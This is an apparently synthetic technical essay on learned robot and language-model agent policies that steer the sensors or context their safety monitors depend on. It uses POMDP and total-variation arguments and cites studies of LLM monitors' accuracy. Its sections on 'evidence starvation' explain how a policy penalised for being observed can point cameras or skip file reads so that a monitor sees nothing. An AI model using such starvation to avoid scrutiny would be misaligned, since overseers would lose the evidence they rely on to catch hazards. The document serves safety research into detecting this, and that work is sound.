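# Learned policies that control the sensors their safety monitors depend on

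## How acting, sensing and monitoring become linked

Many AI systems control part of their own input. For example, a robot turns its camera, and a language-model agent picks which files to open. The component that makes these choices, called the policy, maps what the system has observed so far to its next action. Developers often add a monitor, a separate component or person that reads evidence about the system and can raise an alarm, block an action or give a verdict. Engineers can design the policy and the monitor separately, but they become linked when the monitor's evidence comes through a sensor that the policy controls.

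A four-legged robot with a single camera on a motorised mount could combine two published systems. For control, it could use the neural network that Gökbakan, Caron and Souères (2026) built in simulation in *LEAP*, which sets the robot's forward speed and turning rate and how fast the camera pans and tilts. For monitoring, it could use the collision filter that Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) built in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* for a wheeled robot with a fixed, forward-facing camera. The filter reads three recent camera frames, the robot's speed and the command that the navigation policy has just proposed. It then outputs a safe command, ideally the smallest correction that keeps the robot clear of obstacles. On the combined robot, the policy would move the camera that supplies the filter's frames.

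In each cycle, the policy proposes a body command, such as straight ahead at 1.5 metres per second, and a camera command, such as pan left at 0.9 radians per second (both are top speeds in LEAP). The monitor checks the body command and passes or corrects it. The motors then act, and the camera takes a new frame in whatever direction it now points. The policy uses this frame to choose the next pair of commands, and the monitor uses it to check the next body command. The cycle repeats every tenth of a second.

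LEAP's camera covers 87 degrees horizontally, so the path straight ahead leaves the frame once the camera pans past 43.5 degrees. At full speed that takes about 0.85 seconds, during which the robot covers nearly 1.3 metres. After that, it walks toward ground that no current image shows. The policy keeps a map of terrain it observed earlier, but the filter has only its three frames. Yoo and colleagues trained the filter to react to a person only if that person was in the field of view in at least one of those frames. This was sensible, since a network cannot learn to react to someone absent from its input. But when the policy steers the camera, it also determines which people the filter can protect.

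Some monitors do not depend on where the policy points the sensors. One example is the guard in *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026), which vetoes risky forward steps. It reads depth in every direction around the robot, so the direction the robot faces does not determine which obstacles the guard can detect. A monitor that relies on one steerable camera lacks this coverage. The paper tested six navigation agents in a simulator that lets an agent slide along obstacles, and found contact with obstacles in 38.5 to 56.8 percent of the runs that counted as successes. When the simulator blocked agents at obstacles instead, the guard cut collision steps by 62 to 98 percent across five agents.

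### The loop in symbols

The standard model of an agent that acts without seeing the full state of the world is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In the version that Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set out, the world is in some state s. The agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s, a, s′). The agent collects an expected reward R(s, a). It never receives s′ itself. It receives an observation o, which has probability O(s′, a, o). From its observations the agent maintains a belief b, a probability for each possible state, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

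b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

In that formula, the action appears in T because it changes the world and in O because it changes what the agent observes.

The robot's action can be split into two parts, a = (u, c), where u is the body command and c is the camera command. *Active Vision Reinforcement Learning under Limited Visual Observability* (Shang and Ryoo, 2023) makes this split. A body action changes the state, with probability p(s′ | s, u), while a sensing action changes only the observation, with probability p(o | s, c). If c points the camera away from a doorway, the image has the same probability whether or not someone is standing there, so it doesn't change the belief about the doorway.

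In a POMDP, only the agent uses the observations, but in a monitored system the monitor uses them too. The history up to time t is hₜ = (o₁, …, oₜ). The policy computes its next action from hₜ, and the monitor computes its verdict from all of hₜ or a recent part of it. Every observation in hₜ depends on the policy's earlier camera commands, so the policy shapes the monitor's input without changing the monitor, even if the designers never considered the monitor when they trained the policy.

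The split into u and c is an idealisation. Kaelbling and colleagues draw no line between acting and gathering information, because in general every action does both. For example, stopping to ask a question delays a robot, and a robot that crashes into a wall learns that the corridor is a dead end. Moving the robot's body also moves its camera, so a sharp turn during forward motion can bring a nearby obstacle into view too late for the robot to react. *CARE* (2025), a collision-avoidance method for robots that navigate by camera, therefore makes the robot rotate on the spot until it roughly faces its new direction before it advances.

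### Where the idea of active perception comes from

Active perception means choosing viewpoints or measurements during operation instead of receiving a fixed stream. The roboticist Ruzena Bajcsy argued for it in a technical report, *Active Perception* (1988), objecting that machine perception consisted mostly of static analysis of passively sampled data. In *Active Perception and Exploratory Robotics* (1989), she separated sensing actions, which acquire data, from manipulatory actions, which change the scene. *Revisiting Active Perception* (Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos, 2016) traces the practice to Shakey, a mobile robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed from 1966 to 1972, and to a 1970 dissertation by Martin Tenenbaum in which a computer controlled the parameters of its own camera.

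A single trained network can now control a robot's movements and its sensors together. In *LoGo*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) put such a policy on a full-size humanoid, where it controls 22 leg and arm joints and the head joint that aims the depth sensor. The policy in *ActiveScale* (2026) sets the poses of two robot arms and a movable camera in the same action. In both LoGo and LEAP, the robot learns where to look from the task reward, without being told where to look during training.

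*Active Visual Perception*, a review by Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), counts a movement as active perception only if the system selects it partly for the visual evidence it is expected to bring. A robot that collects images while following a fixed route does not qualify. This distinction hardly matters for a monitor. If the camera swings away from a doorway, the monitor loses the same information whether the policy moved it to inspect something else or it moved as a by-product of walking. "Sensing action" here therefore means any action that changes what the system observes, whatever the reason for it.

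That meaning also covers language-model agents. *PABU* (2026) models their tasks as a POMDP in which a tool request is an action and the text that comes back is an observation. For an office agent, *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) takes the hidden state to be the company's whole digital workspace, perhaps millions of files along with settings and system logs, while the agent receives only the response to its latest request. Opening a file and calling a tool are both sensing actions. So is deleting text from the active context (the text the model receives at its next step), because it changes what the model observes. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (Xu, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes a system in which a single model chooses whether to use an ordinary tool, archive a block of context, delete a block or give an answer. The agent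 can read an archived block back from storage but cannot recover a deleted one, although the surrounding software still logs the raw transcript. A monitor that reads this log keeps any evidence the agent deleted, but a monitor that reads only the active context loses it. Neither monitor has the contents of a file the agent never opened.

### Evidence starvation and three other failures

Evidence starvation occurs when a policy's sensing actions leave a monitor without the observations it needs, although every observation it does receive is true. Tampering means making a sensor's output or a record false. Suppose a robot is walking down a corridor when a person steps out of a doorway on the right. The monitor raises no alarm and the robot hits the person. Evidence starvation, tampering, a broken sensor or a poor monitor could each explain the missing alarm.

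| Failure | What happened | What the monitor received | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence starvation | The policy panned the camera left to inspect a junction | Accurate images of the left side, none of the doorway | A view of the doorway |
| Tampering | The policy or an intruder replaced the live images with images of an empty corridor | False images of the doorway | A protected image feed |
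| Sensor failure | The camera faced the doorway, but its lens had fogged | Images too blurred to use | A working camera |
| Misreading | The camera faced the doorway and worked | A clear image of the person, which the monitor classed as open floor | A better monitor |

A remedy for one of these failures does not fix the others. Cryptographic signatures on the camera feed would expose the replaced images but not the starvation case, where every image would carry a valid signature. A better classifier would catch the misreading but do little about the unseen doorway because, as Li and colleagues note in their review, a stronger perception model cannot fully compensate for evidence the system never acquired.

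The same holds for software agents. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) describes an audit method that takes all its evidence from channels the agents cannot manipulate, including logs of every tool call. This protects well against falsified records, but even a perfect log of tool calls contains nothing from a document that no call requested. The method also takes snapshots of the environment before and after each run, which can provide evidence that does not depend on what the agent chose to read.

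A monitor starved of sensor data can still detect that data is missing. In LEAP's terrain map, a patch of ground that the camera has not covered starts with an estimated height of zero, level with the robot's feet, a wide uncertainty of one metre and a count of zero measurements. A monitor that read only the height would misread an unseen pit as flat floor, because it would treat missing data as evidence that the ground is safe. If it also read the count, it could stop the robot until the camera had covered the patch.

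Evidence can also reach a collision monitor too late for the robot to stop. *SEAMLiS* (2026) considers robots that explore with limited sensors, starting from planners that treat unknown space as free. Its safety condition requires the robot to observe the point where its path enters unknown space while that point is still at least the robot's braking distance away.

### Three routes to starvation

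Why would a policy leave the doorway out of view? The usual tool for answering is the value of information, the expected gain in a decision-maker's own objective from making an observation before deciding. If G is the total reward that follows, the value of a look is

V = E over o [ max over u of E(G | u, o) ] − max over u of E(G | u)

The first term is what the policy can expect if it looks and then picks its best body command. The second is what it can expect if it picks without looking. Let k be the cost of the look. Suppose also that the designers subtract a penalty λ whenever the monitor detects a violation, and that the look would expose one with probability p. A policy that maximises its reward then looks when

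V > k + λp

A trained network only approximates this rule, but each term in it corresponds to a way of starving the monitor.

**The observation has no value for the task.** V is zero when nothing the camera could show would change the best body command. Gökbakan and colleagues trained a comparison policy that received the true terrain maps, and it never learned to control the camera because it didn't need the camera's view. A monitor on that robot would have received images of whatever the camera happened to face. LEAP's reward covers progress, reaching the goal, falls and time. A monitor responsible for bystanders would need views of them, which none of those terms rewards unless a bystander also blocks the route.

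**Observing uses time or other resources.** Here V is above zero but below k. In LEAP, a detour to look at something and come back earns no progress reward and loses 0.002 points per step, on top of the usual discount on later rewards. A half-second stop to look around takes five steps, so it loses 0.01 points. A fall loses 2.5 points. Leaving aside discounting and the reward that a fall forfeits, the stop is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a fall by more than 0.4 percentage points. This calculation illustrates the trade-off but should not be taken to describe the trained robot, since Gökbakan and colleagues found that the time penalty had no measurable effect on what the policy learned. In *Active Perception*, Hofmann and Robertson (2015) assign a penalty to each "look" action as well as each "move". They add that a system need not resolve all its uncertainty and should stop once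 it is certain enough to reach its goal, though a monitor may need more certainty than that. For language-model agents, observations use up context space. In the system of Xu and colleagues, an agent that overfills its context cannot use ordinary tools again until it has cleared some room.

**Being observed brings a penalty.** In this case, the look would be worthwhile if λp were zero. Suppose the designers subtract points whenever the monitor records the robot brushing past someone. The robot can keep those points by giving people more room or by facing the camera elsewhere as it passes, and both earn the same reward.

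Only this penalty gives the policy an incentive to avoid the monitor. When V is zero, or when k alone exceeds V, the policy would skip the look even without the penalty (λ = 0). A gap in the monitor's evidence is therefore not by itself a sign of evasion. A better test is to retrain without the penalty and check whether the gap closes.

The two collision monitors above could not have created such an incentive in the experiments that tested them. Pham and colleagues kept every policy frozen, and Yoo and colleagues applied their filter to navigation policies they treated as black boxes. Further training with the monitor in place could create one, because the policy would lose some reward each time the filter slowed the robot. That loss would amount to a penalty on being observed, even if nobody wrote one into the reward.

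## How the choice of observations limits what any monitor can detect

When a policy leaves a doorway out of view, the monitor loses the same evidence regardless of the cause, and a short calculation gives the size of the loss.

A monitor's trace is everything it receives during a run. For a collision monitor, the trace might be a series of camera frames, and for a monitor of a language-model agent, it might be a log of tool calls and results. P0 is the probability distribution of traces when the system is safe, and P1 is the distribution when it is not. The policy's sensing actions affect both distributions. The monitor receives one trace and has to decide which distribution it came from.

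The total variation distance, TV(P0, P1), measures how well the two distributions can be told apart from one sample. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that P0 and P1 assign to the same set of traces. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when no trace can occur under both.

Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of unsafe runs that trigger an alarm and the share of safe runs that do not. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does raising an alarm every time. For every monitor,

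balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV(P0, P1)/2

To prove this, let A be the set of traces on which the monitor raises an alarm. It detects unsafe runs at the rate P1(A) and raises false alarms at the rate P0(A), so

balanced accuracy = ½ [P1(A) + 1 − P0(A)] = ½ + ½ [P1(A) − P0(A)]

The last bracket is the difference between one set's probabilities under P1 and P0, so it cannot exceed TV. A monitor that raises an alarm exactly when the trace is more probable under P1 than under P0 achieves this bound. A monitor that decides partly at random is a mixture of deterministic monitors, so it cannot do better than the best of them.

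The proof assumes nothing about how the monitor works, so the ceiling is the same for a short script, a person and a language model of any size. Xin Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, uses this classical inequality to measure how much of the available evidence language-model monitors fail to use. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, write it in a form that suits rare hazards better, where the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.095 and the operators tolerate false alarms in 1 percent of safe runs, no monitor can detect more than 10.5 percent of unsafe runs.

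### Summaries cannot add evidence

Most monitors read less than the full record. The collision filter described earlier reads three camera frames, and other monitors read a list of extracted features or a written summary. By the data-processing inequality, TV between the summaries is never larger than TV between the full traces. This is because any alarm rule for summaries can also be applied to full traces by computing the summary first. Full traces usually allow other rules as well.

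So a larger vision network cannot raise the ceiling that the frames set. It can still bring a monitor closer to that ceiling, which is calculated for a monitor with perfect knowledge of P0 and P1. Combining two monitors that read the same trace does not raise the ceiling either, because together they act as one monitor of that trace. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a similar result without probabilities, showing that an evaluator gives the same output for any two inputs it cannot tell apart. An extra monitor therefore refines the evaluation only if it can distinguish two inputs that none of the existing monitors can tell apart.

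When the total variation distance (TV) is zero, no summary of the observations helps a monitor distinguish the two cases. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) applies this to models that rank shares. If a model's inputs have the same distribution in two market regimes, a monitor cannot use the mean, median, quantiles or variance of the model's scores to tell the regimes apart better than chance, however many shares the model scores.

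Cao and colleagues found that runtime checks can miss failures when they leave out evidence contained in the execution records. In their study, AI agents wrote programs for games and software services, along with checks meant to flag broken assumptions. The researchers then changed the environment so that many programs failed. In Seaquest, an arcade game in which a submarine rescues divers, the checks written by OpenAI's coding agent Codex missed 52 percent of the failures. Misses fell to 4 percent when the researchers kept the programs fixed and added statistics from the same execution records. They added about seven statistics per failure on average, chosen because they had revealed the change in other programs. Adding the same number of unrelated statistics left misses at 50 percent, while adding 32 randomly drawn statistics also reduced them to 4 percent.

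### A camera that covers the hazard a tenth of the time

Suppose that at each step a robot's camera covers a hazard zone with probability q = 0.1, whether or not there is a hazard. A frame of the zone reveals a hazard with probability 0.95 and never shows one that isn't there. The monitor can then receive three things in a single step:

| What the monitor receives | Probability if safe (P0) | Probability if hazardous (P1) |
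|---|---|---|
| The zone is out of view | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The zone is in view and looks clear | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| The zone is in view with a visible hazard | 0 | 0.095 |

TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two columns, which is 0.095. The accuracy ceiling is therefore 0.5 + 0.0475 = 0.5475, barely better than guessing. A perfect detector would raise it only to 0.55. Doubling the coverage to 0.2 with the original detector would raise it to 0.595, because missing views account for nearly all of the lost accuracy.

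If the hazard persists for twenty steps and the camera's coverage is independent from one step to the next, the chance of detecting the hazard becomes 1 − 0.905²⁰, or about 86 percent, and the ceiling rises to 0.93. The camera never covers the zone in about 12 percent of hazardous runs, and in only 1.4 percent does it cover the zone without the detector revealing the hazard.

On average, the camera covers the zone twice in those twenty steps. A monitor that could aim the camera itself would need two steps for two views and would detect the hazard with probability 0.9975. Statisticians call choosing which observations to make controlled sensing. Nitinawarat, Atia and Veeravalli (2012) showed in *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing* that a tester with only two hypotheses to separate can do no better in the long run than to keep making the single most informative kind of observation.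 A monitor that depends on the policy's camera cannot do this, because the policy decides where the camera points.

If the policy never observes the zone, q is zero and the two columns of the table are identical. The monitor's detection rate then equals its false alarm rate however long the run lasts, so a monitor that raises no false alarms detects nothing. The same is true of a file that an agent never opens, if nothing else in the trace depends on the file's contents.

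A lemma from the study of bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses which option to sample, puts this more generally. It measures evidence by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between a trace's probabilities under the two hypotheses. As *Exact Regret Frontiers and Externality Scheduling in Centralized Serial-Dictatorship Bandits* (2026) states it, for a fixed policy that chooses from its recorded history,

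total evidence = Σ (expected number of looks of each kind) × (evidence per look of that kind)

In the camera example, a clear view of the zone is twenty times as probable without a hazard as with one, so each clear view provides 4.3 bits of evidence against a hazard. A safe run of twenty steps contains two such views on average, which together provide 8.6 bits. Views in other directions provide no evidence, no matter how many there are.

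Longer runs help less when the camera's coverage is not independent from step to step. Suppose the policy picks one of ten routes at random at the start, and only one route keeps the zone in view. The camera still covers the zone a tenth of the time on average, but in nine runs out of ten it never does, so TV cannot exceed 0.1 however long the run is. *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains* (Kiefer and Sistla, 2015) studies this problem for systems that move at random between hidden states and emit an observation from each. It proves that a monitor reading one run can make its error arbitrarily small only if TV between the full, infinite observation sequences equals 1. In that case, the error can shrink exponentially with the number of observations. For some pairs of systems TV is below 1, and the error stays above some positive level no matter how many observations the monitor reads.

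Detection also depends on how much each observation reveals. In the camera example, one image of the hazard is enough to identify it. A noisy sensor that sounds in 50 percent of safe steps and 59.5 percent of hazardous ones has the same TV per step, 0.095. But a monitor using that sensor would need about 130 independent steps to detect 86 percent of hazards, and it would raise false alarms in 14 percent of safe runs. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) cites a matching rule of thumb from work on detecting AI-written text: reliable detection takes on the order of 1/δ² independent samples when TV for one sample is δ.

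### When the absence of a look is evidence

So far the camera's direction has carried no evidence of its own, because the policy looked at the zone equally often with and without a hazard. The direction also carries no evidence of its own under any policy that chooses commands only from history in the trace. Write the trace as a sequence of camera commands and observations, c₁, o₁, c₂, o₂ and so on. Its probability is the product of the probability of each command given the history so far and the probability of each observation given the command and the history. For such a policy, the command probabilities are the same under P0 and P1, so they cancel from the ratio and only the observations can distinguish the hypotheses. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this cancellation to prove limits on how quickly a learner can identify the best option.

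The cancellation fails when the policy has information that the monitor lacks. For example, a robot might have a microphone that the monitor does not read, and the policy might have learned to turn the camera away from certain sounds. The camera commands would then depend on the hazard in a way that the rest of the trace does not explain.

Suppose such a policy looks at the zone in 10 percent of steps when there is no hazard and never when there is one. No image ever shows the hazard, but a view of the zone has probability 0.1 under P0 and zero under P1, so TV is 0.1 and the ceiling is 0.55. A monitor reaches this ceiling by raising an alarm whenever the camera points elsewhere, which catches every hazard but also raises a false alarm in 90 percent of safe steps. One step gives only weak evidence, but evidence accumulates over many steps. If the steps are independent, a monitor that raises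 an alarm after twenty steps without a look at the zone would catch every hazard and raise a false alarm in only 12 percent of safe runs.

Only a monitor that records where the camera pointed can use this evidence. A monitor that stores only its detector's hits has an empty record in both cases, so the total variation distance (TV) between the two records is zero. The trace should therefore include the sensing actions as well as the observations they produced. The monitor also needs a baseline for how often the policy normally looks, and it will raise false alarms if the policy turns away for a harmless reason, such as a busier task elsewhere. If the policy never looks at the zone in either case, the missing looks provide no evidence.

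How often a hospital tests a patient can indicate how healthy the patient is, even without the test results. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia in *Hidden in plain sight*. Patients in class 4 of a standard scale of health before surgery had laboratory results on about five times as many days as patients in class 1, the healthiest.

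*Making Use Of What You Don't See*, by Hoffmann, Spranger and colleagues, uses the absence of an expected landmark to help a robot work out its position. They note that an absence carries less information than a sighting, since a sensor often misses a landmark within its range. Their method therefore depends on a careful model of when the sensor should have detected one. It uses cases where the sensor covered the landmark's expected position and detected nothing, which is different evidence from a sensor that never covered that position. A monitor cannot distinguish these cases from a trace that omits camera directions.

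Cao and colleagues found a monitoring program that missed a total failure in the game Seaquest. The program checked that touching a diver added one to the number of divers on board. After the researchers made divers swim away from the submarine, the submarine never touched one, so the check never gave a verdict. Rescues fell from 3.6 per episode to zero, but the program raised no alarms in ten episodes.

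The team then tested whether such silences were useful evidence across all 20 Seaquest programs with checks. They first learned from normal runs how often each check was usually contradicted, and raised an alarm when the count left that range. This missed 61 percent of failures and raised false alarms in 3 percent of unchanged episodes. When they also learned how often each check was usually confirmed, a count that drops when a check stops applying, misses fell to 15 percent and false alarms rose only to 4 percent. They had chosen these settings on the same data used to measure the results. With the settings fixed, the rule missed 11 to 20 percent of failures for other Codex programs in three domains, but 48 percent for programs written by six other models. Recording when checks apply can evidently recover a good deal of lost evidence, though how much depends on the program.

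### Missing evidence and poor use of evidence

A monitor may perform badly because it lacks evidence or because it fails to use the evidence it has. Comparing its performance with the ceiling distinguishes the two, but this requires knowing the total variation distance (TV). TV is unknown for most real systems, so Xu built a test in which it is known by construction.

The test concerns a service that many customers share. A user asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and an assistant states a value. The monitor must decide whether the value is the user's own or has leaked from another customer's data. For each of 40 kinds of detail, Xu prepared four interchangeable values, drew two at random and flipped a fair coin to decide which belonged to the user. The assistant states the user's value in a safe run and the other value in a leak. Because the assignment is random, the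 transcripts have the same distribution in both cases and TV is exactly zero.

The monitors were nine language models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They date from 2024 to mid-2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how well the models of late 2026 use evidence, but the same ceiling applies to newer models.

Xu then varied what the monitors received. Some got a second, executed run of the same request in which only the other customer's data had changed. If the stated value changes too, it must have come from that data. Others got the user's true value from storage. Xu tested each condition with and without an explicit rule for comparing the values. The mean balanced accuracies were:

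| Evidence | Without a comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4%, with the second run only imagined |
| Two executed runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the stored true value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

Asking a model to imagine the second run did not help. The model computed the imagined run from the trace it already had, so by the data-processing inequality the imagined run could not add information. The imagined value matched the real one only 1.2 percent of the time, mostly because the models repeated the value they were given. Executing the run does bring new evidence from the system, but the models largely wasted it when they had no procedure for using it. One model scored 49 percent even with the correct answer in its input.

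Longer transcripts did not help monitors that were given only one run. Their accuracy stayed between 49.6 and 50.3 percent when Xu embedded the exchange in agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. The pattern was the same on a production inference server with a real caching bug, where monitors scored 51.0 percent with one run, 63.5 percent with two, and 92.6 percent with two runs and the rule. The personal details in that test were still synthetic.

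An earlier version of the test shows how easily a trace can contain unintended evidence. Xu had written the pairs of values by hand, and two frontier language models certified that none of the 40 pairs could be judged from one run. A simple statistical test then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. Removing that clue cut the score with a stored value and no rule from 90 to 68.2 percent.

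To measure poor use of evidence, Xu made some leaks visible by taking the leaked value from the wrong category, such as "O+" for a delivery address. TV equals the share of leaks made visible this way. When every leak was visible, TV was 1 and a 20-line script scored 100 percent, but the nine models averaged 60.9 percent and the best reached 70. Xu then instructed seven of the models to check whether the value was the right kind for the field, which raised their mean score from 58.9 to 83.8 percent. The same instruction left them at chance when TV was zero. Most of the shortfall at TV = 1 therefore arose because the models did not make this check. Xu does not explain the remaining 16 points, some of which could be due to weaker ability.

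A trace can also contain evidence that a monitor can't use without particular knowledge. In a control test, a single designated value from the right category marked the leaks. TV was again 1, but using this evidence required knowing which value had been designated, and the models scored 49.8 percent. Xu therefore divides a monitor's shortfall from perfect accuracy into the parts due to evidence missing from the trace, knowledge the monitor lacks, and evidence the monitor could have used but didn't.

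Monitors that read a language model's written reasoning face similar limits. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) proved that reading the reasoning as well as the prompt can improve an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2I), where I is the information the reasoning adds about the monitored property. They found that a real monitor falls short of the ideal when it misreads what the reasoning implies about the model's output, or misjudges whether that output has the property. Modeling the target model more closely can reduce the first error, and more capacity or computation can reduce the second. Neither changes I, but training the target model to write more informative reasoning can increase it.

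A second run helps a monitor detect a leak only if the monitor compares the part of the output where the leak appears. Xu tested leaks that appeared either in the requested field or in a passing remark. Monitors that compared only the requested field caught 99.7 percent of the leaks in that field but 1.4 percent of the leaks in remarks. Monitors told to flag any difference caught 90.4 percent of the leaks in remarks, but they also flagged 75.7 percent of safe runs because the service's wording varied from run to run.

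Xu also let the models answer "cannot verify" when a single run did not provide enough evidence to decide, but they gave that answer only 12.6 percent of the time. Llama-3.1-8B approved 98 percent of leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81 percent of safe runs.

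## How a policy trained on a task learns where to look

In the camera example, the coverage q was given, but in a trained system it depends largely on the reward. A policy trained only on a task learns to look at a place when the view could change its next move and the change would gain more reward than is lost by looking. With no penalty for being observed, the rule from the first section reduces to V > k, where V is the value of information and k is the reward lost by looking.

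Suppose a robot comes to a bridge that is clear with probability 0.95. Crossing earns 1 point if the bridge is clear and loses 1 if it is broken, because the robot falls. A detour earns 0.5. Crossing without looking earns 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.90 on average, which beats the detour. A robot that looks first can cross if the bridge is clear and take the detour if it is broken, which earns 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975 on average. Looking therefore adds 0.075 points, so a policy that maximizes its average score skips the look if looking deducts 0.1 points.

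Now suppose the operator counts a fall as −20. Crossing without looking is then worth −0.05, so the best choice without a look is the detour, at 0.5. Looking first is still worth 0.975, since a robot that looks never falls, so the value of the look rises to 0.475. A policy trained with the −1 penalty still crosses without looking. By the operator's count it gets −0.05 per bridge, while looking first would get 0.875 after the 0.1 deduction for the look. Training did optimize the reward it was given, but that reward penalized falls too little. Because the policy doesn't look, a monitor that shares its camera also gets no view of the bridge.

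The probability h that the bridge is broken also matters. Below h = 0.25, the policy would cross if it couldn't look, so a look helps only when the bridge is broken, and V = 1.5h. Above 0.25, it would take the detour, so a look helps only when the bridge is clear, and V = 0.5(1 − h). If looking takes 0.1 off the reward, it is worthwhile when h is between about 7 and 80 percent. With a fall counted as −20, it is worthwhile from about 0.5 percent upward. The policy therefore doesn't check bridges with a risk between 0.5 and 7 percent, although the operator would want them checked. Operators often install monitors to catch rare hazards with heavy losses like these.

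The rule also has a sharp threshold. The ideal policy looks at every bridge of the original kind when the penalty for a look is 0.07, and at none when it is 0.08. Coverage drops from 1 to 0, and the monitor loses its evidence about those bridges. Trained networks change less sharply, but near the threshold two policies can earn almost the same reward while observing very different amounts, so a task score is a poor guide to how much a policy observes. *Hamiltonian Potential Optimization for Partially Observed Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) compares two solutions to one control problem that have similar expected costs. Given the same beliefs, one sensed between 69 percent less and 191 percent more than the other.

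Engineers can create the same gap when they choose the sensors. *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (2026) studies which sensors to switch on within a budget so that an agent still reaches its goal efficiently. A sensor that covers a hazard away from every useful route adds nothing to that objective.

### Learning when a measurement is worth its cost

One branch of reinforcement learning studies this decision in isolation. Its standard model is the action-contingent noiselessly observable Markov decision process, or ACNO-MDP, a POMDP in which the agent can buy a perfect observation at any step. As Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023), in *Act-Then-Measure*, set it out, a step runs as follows:

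1. The agent starts with a belief b. It chooses a control action a and a measurement m, which is 1 to measure and 0 to skip.
2. The world moves from state s to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The measurement has no effect on this.
3. The agent receives the reward R(s, a), minus a cost c if it measured.
4. If it measured, it observes s′ exactly. Otherwise it receives an empty observation.
5. It updates its belief. After a measurement it is certain of the state. Without one, it has to predict the new state from its old belief and the action it took.

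The value of measuring, net of the cost, is

MV = −c + γ Σₛ b′(s) [ max over a of Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_b) ]

Here b′ is the predicted belief after the control action, γ discounts later rewards, and Q(s, a) is the agent's expected total reward after action a in state s. The action a_b is the best single choice for an agent that doesn't measure. The bracket is the reward that agent loses in state s by having to use the same action in every state. The agent measures when MV is at least zero, which is the bridge rule with the cost moved to the other side. In the paper's example, the best action without a measurement succeeds 80 percent of the time and a measurement makes success certain, so the agent measures if the cost is at most 0.2.

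Agents can fail to learn this rule. *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early algorithm, AMRL-Q, whose agent learned to predict the next state and gradually replaced measurements with its own predictions. In the paper's tests, this did not harm the learned policy. Krale and colleagues later found that AMRL-Q updates its estimates for "act and measure" and "act without measuring" from the same reward and next state. The estimate for measuring is therefore always c lower than the estimate for not measuring, so the agent ends up never measuring, however useful the information.

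Krale and colleagues tested this in a small environment where an agent could try again after a measurement revealed a bad state, and where measuring was worthwhile up to a cost of 0.16. AMRL-Q took no measurements even at 0.05. The other algorithms did measure at 0.05, but they stopped before the cost reached 0.16. At a cost of 0.10, the best policy measures 1.25 times per episode on average. A planning-based algorithm never measured at that cost, while the two versions of Krale and colleagues' own method averaged 0.50 and 1.14 measurements. A learned policy can therefore skip observations that would have been worthwhile even for its own task, and a monitor that relies on the same observations loses them too.

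Some designs reward the agent for skipping measurements. In *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn, 2023), the agent picks an action and how many times to repeat it before measuring again. In a pole-balancing task, each step earned 1 point if the agent measured and 1.1 if it didn't. The trained agent took 1.27 unmeasured steps for every measured one.

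*Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that measuring leaves the world unchanged. It studies a health app that decides when to suggest a walk and when to survey users about their commitment to being active. Too many surveys make users less engaged. The paper splits the advantage of measuring into an immediate gain from a better-informed decision, which is never negative, and a delayed effect on later states, which can be negative. In simulations built from the data of 42 participants, always sending the survey worked best when surveys did no harm. When surveys did a little harm and the answers could change the best action, a learned schedule worked best. When the answers hardly mattered to the decision, the harm favored never surveying.

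*Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (2025) develops theory for the related case where an agent's ordinary actions affect when it next observes the state. This is closer to the situation of a robot whose camera moves with its body. The objective is still the agent's own reward, so an observation that would help only a monitor adds nothing to it.

### Learning to look without a reward for looking

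LEAP, the simulated four-legged robot from the first section, shows how far task reward alone can shape a camera policy. The robot starts on unfamiliar terrain and has to find a goal whose position it does not know. A floating sphere marks the goal, and the robot can detect it only when the camera covers it. Gökbakan and colleagues generated five kinds of terrain, most with hazards that a level, forward-facing camera would miss:

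- **Islands:** platforms surrounded by deadly moats, with a few narrow crossings.
- **Crests:** a slope in three stages, joined by sunken bridges that are visible only from close by.
- **Pillars:** a dense field of pillars with open alleys and dead ends.
- **Bridges:** two decks joined by one sound bridge and one decoy with a hidden pit.
- **Decoys:** a central platform between two others, with three short bridges to each, only one of which is clear.

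No term in the reward refers to the camera. Looking somewhere can increase the reward only later, if it helps the robot make progress or avoid a fall.

Camera control is hard to learn because, in the paper's phrase, "moving the sensor hurts before it helps." A network that reads raw images adapts to the viewpoints it has trained on. When the camera turns somewhere new, the images are unfamiliar and the robot performs worse, so training discourages the turn before the policy has learned to use the new view.

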